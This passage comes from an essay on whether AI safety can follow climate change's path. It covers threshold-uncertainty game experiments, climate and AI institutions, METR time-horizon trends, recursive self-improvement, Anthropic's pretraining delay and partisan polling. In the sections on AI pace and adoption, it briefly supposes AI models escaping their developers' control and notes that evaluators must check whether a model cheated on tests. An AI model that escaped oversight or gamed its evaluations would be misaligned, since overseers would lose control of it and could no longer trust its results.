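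15/W > 0.95, or W < 15.8

A range of 145 to 155 is narrow enough, but 140 to 160 is too wide. With the wider range, each player does better by letting others buy the expensive chips, although the group as a whole would gain from buying them.

Scientists might narrow the range of possible thresholds as the danger approaches. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with 240 people in groups of six, who contributed money over ten rounds. When groups knew that they needed $120, 90% of them raised it. When they knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, 30% raised $120. With a warning halfway through that narrowed the range to $84–156, 40% did, and with one that narrowed it to $108–132, 70% did. The last result looks promising, but with only ten groups in each condition, the difference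 between 30% and 70% could be due to chance.

When other students, in Vienna, played a game much like Barrett and Dannenberg's, cooperation did not collapse. They mostly kept their pledges, and uncertainty about the threshold made no clear difference as long as only the group's total counted. Uncertainty greatly reduced success in a weakest-link version, in which every player had to reach the threshold individually. When players knew that each of them needed 15 chips, nine of ten groups succeeded. When the threshold could be anything from 10 to 20, the average chance of success was 15%. Average contributions were about the same in both cases, but a few players who gave little were enough to make their groups fail.

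AI developers are in a worse position than any of the players in these experiments, because nobody can give even a reliable range for the capability at which people might lose control. If one developer crossing that threshold is enough to cause a disaster, the Vienna weakest-link game is the closest comparison. The experiments suggest that better measurement would help little unless it removed most of the uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when uncertainty is large, countries need an enforcement mechanism, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

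Under their theory, if the loss in the game were €150 instead of €15, the critical width would be about 158 chips, and cooperation should survive in every version. The loss from an AI catastrophe would be enormous, so even a very uncertain threshold could justify restraint. But restraint is justified only if it makes the catastrophe less likely, and a developer may expect a rival to go ahead anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a greater risk of existential catastrophe does not halt a race. It also cites work by Growiec and Prettner in which such risk makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing it.

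Students played these games for small stakes. The leaders of frontier developers know one another and make decisions repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier. Talking also helped in the Vienna weakest-link game with a known threshold. Three of ten groups succeeded before players could exchange pledges, and nine of ten did afterwards, even though the pledges were not binding.

### What have the institutions changed?

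The successful groups agreed about the danger and had some confidence in each other's promises, and institutions for both climate change and AI risk try to create the same conditions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, reviews climate research, and governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute the science later. Its first report helped lead to the UN climate convention of 1992. But yearly emissions from fossil fuels have risen by roughly two-thirds since then, so agreement on the science was not enough to reduce them.

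The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, is the closest equivalent. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the experts who write it have the final say over the text. This makes the report quicker to produce and less vulnerable to political bargaining, but it leaves governments less committed to the findings. The report has given officials a common summary of the evidence, but there is little sign so far that it has changed what developers build or release.

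The Paris Agreement relies on pledges that countries choose for themselves. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, explain that negotiators removed most legal obligations so that the American president could join without a Senate vote. They present this as a general choice between breadth and depth, because stricter rules attract fewer members. For AI, an agreement needs breadth if the main threat is the least careful developer, but strict rules for a few companies could achieve more if the main threat is the leading developer.

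The earlier Kyoto Protocol required more from fewer countries. It set emissions limits for only 38 wealthy ones, which left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing, as Anomaly points out. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, and projected warming has since fallen, although cheap solar power also contributed. Hurlstone and colleagues see an uncomfortable parallel between the agreement and the experiments, in which players who faced an uncertain threshold pledged less than they had proposed and contributed less than they had pledged.

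AI companies have made similar pledges. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen of them promised to publish frameworks that define intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Several companies then published frameworks, so the promise did change what they put in writing. The evidence that they became better prepared is weaker. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, gave seven leading companies in the summer of 2025. None scored above a D for planning against existential risk, though they may have improved since.

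The AI talks between the United States and China resemble climate diplomacy most closely. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat AI at an earlier round much as it had treated climate change, as a technical subject that could also help stabilise relations. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk until their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Next Web noted that the meeting produced no schedule, working group or signed text.

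Bessent's aim addresses a weakest-link problem and resembles the shared interest that made the nuclear treaty possible. But it would be hard to reconcile with the open-weight models that companies such as DeepSeek publish.

China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the May summit, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted afterwards that the US government had issued no parallel statement. The announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Before the summit, China's ambassador to the US, Xie Feng, had urged both sides to "check brakes before setting off", which suggests China might discuss more than the spread of powerful models. Neither government has shown that the talks have made any developer more careful.

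## Does AI move too fast for the solar route?

AI is advancing too fast for safety technology to become cheap the way solar panels did, through decades of rising sales. But software can improve and spread faster than solar panels did, because researchers can redesign a safety method in months and developers can give it to every user at once. It is harder to find out whether the method works before an irreversible failure occurs.

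### How long does the solar route take?

Wright's law ties the fall in cost to doublings of cumulative production, so the length of the route depends on how often production doubles. At solar's learning rate of 20%, a tenfold fall in cost takes n doublings, where:

0.8ⁿ = 0.1, so n = ln 10 / ln 1.25 ≈ 10.3

If production grows by 25% a year, it doubles about every 3.1 years, and the tenfold fall takes about 32 years. The cost of solar panels fell faster than that between 2010 and 2020, by about 15% a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes about 14 years. For a safety technology to achieve the same fall in three years, its cumulative use would have to double about every three and a half months and end up nearly 1,300 times as large.

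Doubling that often is easy at first and then becomes very hard. Suppose a developer adds a safety filter to a service that handles a billion conversations a month. If traffic stays constant, the filter's cumulative use doubles in the second month. The next doubling takes two months, the one after that four, and the tenth 512 months, or more than 40 years. Cumulative use would keep doubling quickly only if the use of AI itself grew very rapidly.

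This calculation counts against the LessWrong commenter's hope, which rests on Wright's law. But safety software may not need the doublings. Even for solar panels, research lowered the cost far more than repeated production did, and a better design cut the extra computing that Anthropic's misuse filters need by more than 90% in about a year.

### The pace of AI

METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and security tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agents' success rate. In simplified form:

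chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people, so the horizon measures difficulty rather than how long an agent can run.

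In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) estimated that models such as OpenAI's o3 could complete tasks that take a person around 110 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Use of a safety technology would have to double almost exactly as often to finish the solar route in three years.

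Prices are falling just as fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or tenfold every 11 months. If the same rate applied to a dangerous task that costs $1 million with AI today, it would cost about $77,000 in a year and $455 in three years. Almost anyone would soon be able to afford an ability that only governments and large companies can afford now, which would leave little time to prepare safeguards against misuse.

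The benchmark figures probably overstate how well AI does real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so they resemble a job for a new contractor more than the work of an experienced employee. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as thirty-minute ones, so models progressed through that range more easily than METR's chart suggests. But the best models passed that range some time ago, and outside it METR's assumption about difficulty holds up fairly well.

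The gap between tests and real work is a more serious objection. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the benchmark trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The trend implies that by September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for real work at OpenAI, which implies a figure of about 12 minutes.

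The gap is smaller at a lower standard of reliability. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. That suggests a horizon of perhaps three hours at 50% reliability, about a thirteenth of a working week. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when tested on Epoch AI's own work.

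How much this helps the solar argument depends on whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. If performance on real work also doubles every 3.6 months, AI will make up a 13-fold gap in a little over a year and a 133-fold gap in about two, so safety technology gains only a little time. Naam argues that performance is improving much more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. If that continues, safety technology could have much more time.

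### Fewer chances to learn from failure

Rapid AI progress would make safety technology harder to improve even if there were enough time to develop it. Solar manufacturers could sell panels for years, see which ones cracked or lost power, and correct the design. Suppose that people need a year to notice a new kind of AI failure, find its cause and test a remedy. Three years would allow three such rounds, but at METR's latest rate, AI's time horizon would grow tenfold during each one, so people would be applying each remedy to systems quite different from the one that failed.

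Tests of AI also become outdated quickly. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, because those tasks were nearly too easy for the models. The test runs for one model could in theory finish in about a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated.

Faster progress also leaves less time between a warning and the danger. Suppose serious danger begins when AI can complete tasks that would take a person a working year, about fifty times the present horizon. AI would get there in more than three years if the horizon doubled every seven months, but in about 20 months if it doubled every 3.6 months. By comparison, the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs.

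Lateness matters most when a failure is permanent, because a safety method can't help after people have irreversibly lost control of an AI system. If the chance of a permanent disaster is h in each year before the fix arrives, and the fix takes T years, the chance of reaching it safely is:

(1 − h)^T

With h at 5%, that chance is 86% if the fix takes three years, 49% if it takes 14 and 19% if it takes 32. The true value of h is unknown and would probably rise as AI became more capable, which would make long waits even riskier. Many harms from AI, such as fraud and faulty code, are not permanent, so a late fix for them would still be useful.

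### AI that helps build its successors

Unlike solar panels, AI models now do part of the research behind the next generation of models. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If it speeds up progress enough, even the short timetable above could be too long.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's main conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.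 It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Largely because of this finding, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They mean an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly everything.

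Even small speedups have a large effect when they compound. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, ten doublings take about 23 months instead of 36. But nobody has measured that 10%, and a shortage of chips or the time experiments take could stop the acceleration. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. The forecasts for 2027 therefore rely on models gaining abilities they don't yet seem to have.

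Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen steadily. The lab attributed an above-trend score for Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview that appeared on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

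Both statements could be true if progress was getting harder, so that the lab needed AI's help just to keep up its old pace. "Recursive self-improvement" may also mean different things in the two statements, since it can refer to anything from AI-written code to a model that builds its successor alone. The October statement deserves more weight because it came with figures, but one company's experience can't show what is happening at the others.

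### Does slow adoption leave enough time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the speed of invention matters much less than these forecasts suggest. Their essay for Columbia University's Knight Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes inventing AI methods from turning them into products and from adopting those products. They argue that benefits and risks come mainly from adoption, which takes decades. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it.

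Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One problem was that it used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which didn't help spot cases early. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of testing on real roads had to be safe enough to justify a larger one.

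Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5–3.5% of working hours involved it. These figures are old, but the distinction still matters.

If they are right, safety technology has decades to improve while people gradually come to depend on AI. But this wouldn't fully make the solar argument work, because regulators enforce some of the limits they describe, and regulation counts as political support. One of their examples is the American government's supervision of medical devices.

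The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The essay also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken so long to develop because AI needs so much data to learn, and that need could fall.

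Its most important point is that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter more than ordinary customers. AI companies know how to use their newest models and face few obstacles to doing so. A model could speed up research or escape its developer's control before any customer adopts it, so slow adoption offers little protection against the dangers that worry safety advocates most. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for harms that depend on widespread use, such as medical errors and job losses.

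Slow adoption would also reduce the market for safety technology. If few hospitals buy AI systems, few will pay for tools that make those systems reliable, and the tools will improve more slowly.

### Quick fixes and cheap safety research

One large advantage of safety technology over solar power is that developers can replace software much faster than anyone can replace power plants. A coal plant can run for 40 years or more. If a fortieth of the world's coal plants closed each year, closing half of them would take 20 years, however cheap solar power became. AI developers often replace their leading models within months, and they can change the model behind an online service for every customer in a day. Once a good fix exists, they can therefore skip most of the solar route's adoption stage.

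Distributing fixes quickly works best for models that developers run themselves, since they can't recall copies of open-weight models. It also doesn't shorten the time needed to find a fix and test it properly.

Cheaper AI could shorten that time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. OpenAI says it already has a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and it aims to build a full automated researcher by March 2028. If the cost of a given level of AI performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, a safety team with a fixed budget could run 169 times as many checks two years from now.

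But a developer can also use cheaper AI to build more capable systems. Safety catches up only if it gets a larger share of the effort or gains more from automation, and so far it seems to gain less. AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check, while much safety research depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a central task in safety research, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models may well get better at this, but their help will come late if they have already greatly accelerated the rest of AI research by then.

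### Can anyone buy more time?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

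The AI Futures Project expects a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the median delay to dangerous capabilities in the project's model is only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Starting one training run six weeks later delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep developing better training methods during those six weeks, with help from the models they already have. The run that begins in January can then use the extra discoveries, which make up for most of the delay. Losing two to three days out of 42 is roughly what would happen if research continued at 94% of its normal speed.

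But the smaller figure doesn't measure the safety benefit. Better security and six more weeks of alignment work could make the next model safer even if it arrives almost on schedule. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the pause slowed Anthropic. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

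Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the idea with the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland gives the project's own estimates.

| Measure | What it delays | Modelled delay | Source |
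|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

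A short wait for every model has a larger effect than one six-week delay because it slows each generation's contribution to the next. But research continues with the previous model, which is nearly as good, so even the 60-day wait gains only about four months.

Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures comes close to providing that much time. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI. That is longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. Amodei thinks a full stop is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

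The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Those 14 years would be just enough for the cost of safety technology to fall tenfold, if it fell as fast as solar's did between 2010 and 2020. Companies in close competition are very unlikely to wait that long voluntarily, so governments would have to require it, and Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. Making safety cheap at solar's pace would therefore require political action first, and soon, to secure the delay.

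## Does it matter if AI safety becomes a partisan issue, as climate change did?

Partisan conflict over AI safety would do little harm if the safest AI were also the cheapest, because developers would adopt it whatever politicians did. If safety needs laws, the conflict could do a lot of harm, at least in the United States. After American politicians split over climate change, Congress passed major climate policy mainly when one party could do it alone, and the other party then undid much of it. Republican and Democratic voters still largely agree about AI, but this may not last, because they also agreed about the environment in 1990.

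### The argument on LessWrong

The argument about polarisation began in late 2025 in the comments on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025). In this post, the physicist Max Tegmark divided people who worry about AI into those who want their own company or country to build superintelligence first and those who want nobody to race towards it. One commenter agreed that racing was reckless but thought the post's title would turn a discussion into a fight. The commenter wrote that people who argue for caution have the better arguments but are a minority and would do badly in a fight. They cited the United States, where a quarrel over whether humans cause climate change had got in the way of discussing solutions.

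Another participant called this "a pretty low-quality argument". They said that most countries treat climate change as a bipartisan issue, and that polarisation has barely affected the results because other obstacles have mattered far more. They also found it odd to explain an international problem entirely through American politics.

The third participant thought climate change had proved easy to solve despite polarisation. They expected polarisation to matter far more for AI if alignment is too expensive to spread without government support.

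On this view, how much partisanship matters depends on the alignment tax. Suppose polarisation lowers the chance of a safety law from 60% to 20%, and every developer would obey the law if it passed. If the tax is negative and 95% of developers would adopt the safety measure without a law, polarisation reduces expected adoption by 2 percentage points (0.4 × 5). If the tax is high and only 30% would adopt it without a law, the reduction is 28 points (0.4 × 70). The tax seems to be negative for everyday reliability and positive for preventing failures that customers never see, so polarisation would mainly reduce adoption of the measures against the worst outcomes.

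Polarisation probably did so little damage to solar power because solar could rely on governments outside the United States, not for the reason the third participant gave. AI safety has fewer substitutes for American policy, because so many frontier developers are American. European and Californian law can fill part of the gap, but a deadlock in Congress would probably harm AI safety more than it harmed solar power.

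### How far apart are Americans on climate change?

In 1990, more than 70% of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Over the next two decades, Democratic support stayed roughly the same while Republican support fell sharply, as Jeffrey Heninger shows in AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*.

Democrats and Republicans have also moved apart on the cause of global warming. According to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed human pollution in 2001. Now 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans do, so the gap has grown from 20 to 62 points. In *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, Kennedy and Pula (2026) report a 54-point gap in a Pew Research Center survey, which also let people answer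 that they weren't sure or that there was no solid evidence of warming.

Republicans came to doubt human-caused climate change more as the evidence grew, but Americans as a whole did not, contrary to what the reader who warned about polarisation claimed. According to Gallup, the share of all Americans who blame human activity fell to 50% in 2010 and has since risen to 64%.

Republicans also disagree among themselves. Kennedy and Pula found that 48% of those under 30 think the federal government does too little about climate change, compared with 21% of those aged 50 or over. Among all Republicans, 54% want the United States to take part in international climate efforts. Few people in either party are as optimistic about technology as those who make the solar argument. Among Americans who think climate change is harming the country, only 20% think it very likely that new technology will solve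 most of the resulting problems within 30 years.

The second participant was right that the United States is unusual. In a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies, the American gap was almost twice as large as any other country's, and seven countries had no significant gap. Two of those seven, France and South Korea, have about as much partisan conflict as the United States on other subjects.

### Did the split change policy and emissions?

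Congress passed most of America's major environmental laws between the 1960s and 1990, usually with large majorities from both parties, and has passed far fewer since. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but between 1989 and 2001 the United States signed four that the Senate would not ratify. The timing fits the claim that polarisation blocked legislation but doesn't prove it. Congress may also have dealt first with the problems that were cheaper to fix, and cutting carbon dioxide threatened much larger industries than banning a pesticide did.

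Polarisation also changed the kind of policy that could pass. The Inflation Reduction Act became law in 2022 without one Republican vote (Cho, 2022, *How do we deal with the polarization around climate change?*). Democrats passed it through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. In 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to cut short the tax credits for wind and solar power.

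A party with a narrow majority can therefore subsidise a technology but usually can't regulate one. For AI, a single party might be able to use budget reconciliation to fund safety research or give tax credits for audits. It could not easily use it to make developers test their models, because a testing requirement is not mainly about money. Polarisation would then do the most damage where safety is so unprofitable that developers would neglect it even with a subsidy.

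Emissions are weaker evidence that partisanship matters. Global Dashboard's *If the politics of climate change end up polarised* reports that Britain, which had a cross-party consensus, has cut its emissions by 44% since 1990. American emissions in 2022 were only about 3% below their 1990 level. Population growth explains some of the difference, but emissions per person still fell by roughly half in Britain and a quarter in the United States. Britain also replaced much of its coal with gas in the 1990s for reasons unrelated to the climate, and it imports many goods that it used to make.

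Agreement between parties doesn't guarantee action. South Korea has no significant partisan gap on climate change, yet its emissions have more than doubled since 1990. Some British activists argue that their country's parties would have achieved more by competing to be more ambitious than they did by agreeing. Britain's consensus has since broken down. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which an earlier generation of Conservatives had supported.

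The second participant's claim that polarisation barely affected outcomes is therefore more plausible for the world as a whole than for the United States, where polarisation made policy less stable and some kinds of policy nearly impossible.

### How climate change became partisan

The essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) argues that AI safety advocates should keep quiet about unrelated causes. It compares those who don't to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth, then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform. People would wonder whether she believed in the asteroid. The essay accepts that AI safety is itself political, since it involves treaties and regulation.

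It gives two main reasons why climate change became partisan despite its broad appeal. Carbon taxes and drilling restrictions threatened certain industries, which spent decades and billions of dollars portraying climate change as a left-wing cause. The proposed solutions, such as regulation and international coordination, also happened to match what the left already wanted. Activists then made this worse by taking positions on many other issues, which confirmed Republicans' suspicion that climate policy was part of a package they disliked.

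There is good evidence that threatened industries affected climate policy. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) estimates that lobbying lowered the chance of a 2009 bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions becoming law by 13 percentage points. The bill passed the House but died in the Senate. Democrats held close to 60 Senate seats at the time, so partisanship alone can't explain the failure.

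Lobbying may also help explain why politicians are further apart than voters. A researcher interviewed by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy and civil society, describes "some polarization" among the public but "extreme polarization" among legislators. The congressional staff whom lobbyists visited most were the worst at predicting their constituents' views.

An experiment in *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) supports the essay's point about solutions. About 55% of Republicans who read about a free-market remedy for climate change accepted a scientific statement about rising temperatures, compared with 22% of those who read about government regulation. But Republicans also favoured small government in the 1980s, when they supported environmental spending, so dislike of regulation can't explain why the parties split when they did. One of the essay's readers also objected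 that calling regulation left-wing is too simple, since about half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour climate action.

Heninger attributes the timing more to individual decisions. According to *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, scientists and environmentalists allied with Democratic politicians in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. Flawed attempts at legislation followed, including a proposed tax on the energy content of fuels, and fossil fuel companies took the chance to ally with Republicans.

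*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* says Al Gore and Bill Clinton might deserve some blame for the partisan split, but finds no support for the claim that environmentalists had dealt exclusively with one party. It suggests that a split may have been inevitable once governments proposed policies that would seriously hurt fossil fuel companies, since both sides were powerful enough to win over major politicians.

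The international survey is a rough test of that idea. The seven countries without a significant partisan gap were Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. All of them except Britain produce very little oil, gas or coal, so their climate policies had fewer powerful domestic opponents. This favours the reviewer's explanation, but Britain had a large oil industry and still kept its consensus for years. A threatened industry therefore seems to make a partisan split likely but not certain.

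Research on public opinion suggests that politicians' choices matter too. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) found that scientific information had only a minor effect on Americans' concern about climate change between 2002 and 2010, while messages from political leaders and advocacy groups had a large one. This may be why more evidence didn't bring Republicans and Democrats together.

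*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* is weakest where it blames activists' other causes for the partisan gap. That gap was already opening in the 1990s, and according to the reviewer, Heninger's own report says it is unclear how closely environmental groups were tied to social justice then. The essay's advice still seems sensible because following it would require so little: safety organisations would stay nonpartisan, their public figures would keep other opinions to themselves, and the movement would cultivate supporters in both parties.

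One reader thought this was a mistake and wanted AI safety to join the left, which already distrusts AI companies. The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, whereas the safety movement fears that it will work extremely well. The author also named Republicans who have expressed concern, including Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. The author has the better argument as long as passing a law requires votes from both parties.

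### Where American voters stand on AI

Voters in the two parties hold similar views on AI risk itself. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports that over 80% of likely voters surveyed in each party said developers shouldn't build advanced AI until they can control it. The reader who warned Tegmark that advocates of caution were a minority may have been right about people who follow AI closely, but not about voters.

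Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more AI regulation in October, up six points from December 2025. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found almost no difference between the parties in general concern about AI in 2025. The table compares these results with those on climate change.

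| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pollution causes warming (2001) | 72% | 52% | 20 | Gallup |
| Human pollution causes warming (2026) | 90% | 28% | 62 | Gallup |
| The federal government does too little on climate change (2026) | 87% | 31% | 56 | Kennedy and Pula |
| More concerned than excited about AI (2025) | 51% | 50% | 1 | Pew Research Center |
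| AI needs more regulation (2026) | 74% | 61% | 13 | Navigator Research |
| AI must have a guaranteed off switch (2026) | 88% | 83% | 5 | Tech.co |
| AI must pass safety tests before release (2026) | 72% | 72% | 0 | Tech.co |

Voters also don't clearly associate the issue with one party. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more on AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage.

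But the questions in the table are easy to agree with because they don't mention any trade-offs. A Politico poll included one. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. Donald Trump's voters were particularly likely to put a high priority on staying ahead.

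The parties are also moving apart on who should be in charge of AI. Their voters had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but Republicans have since become more favourable and Democrats much less favourable, according to The Washington Times (2026). In 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, The Next Web reports. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Part of this difference probably reflects who is president, so it could reverse in 2029.

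AI's effect on jobs could divide voters for longer. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about how they think AI affects the economy. People who saw AI as a threat to workers preferred policies that delay job losses, while optimists preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining (PsyPost, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). These beliefs already matched party loyalties, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit them.

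The partisan gap on climate change grew by about 1.7 points a year between 2001 and 2026. At that rate, the 13-point gap on AI regulation would take almost 30 years to reach 62 points, which is far too slow to matter if the greatest dangers are close. But opinions of AI companies split within two years, so climate change may be a poor guide to how quickly voters could divide over AI.

### The midterms and the bills in Congress

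Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, especially job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. It expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favour safety did well. If threatened industries did most to make climate change partisan, this is encouraging, though one election may not discourage companies with so much money at stake.

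Transformer also thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but a bill would probably need Republican votes to pass the Senate, and President Trump would then have to sign it. If he vetoed it, two-thirds of both houses would have to vote to override him. Democrats therefore can't regulate AI alone before 2029.

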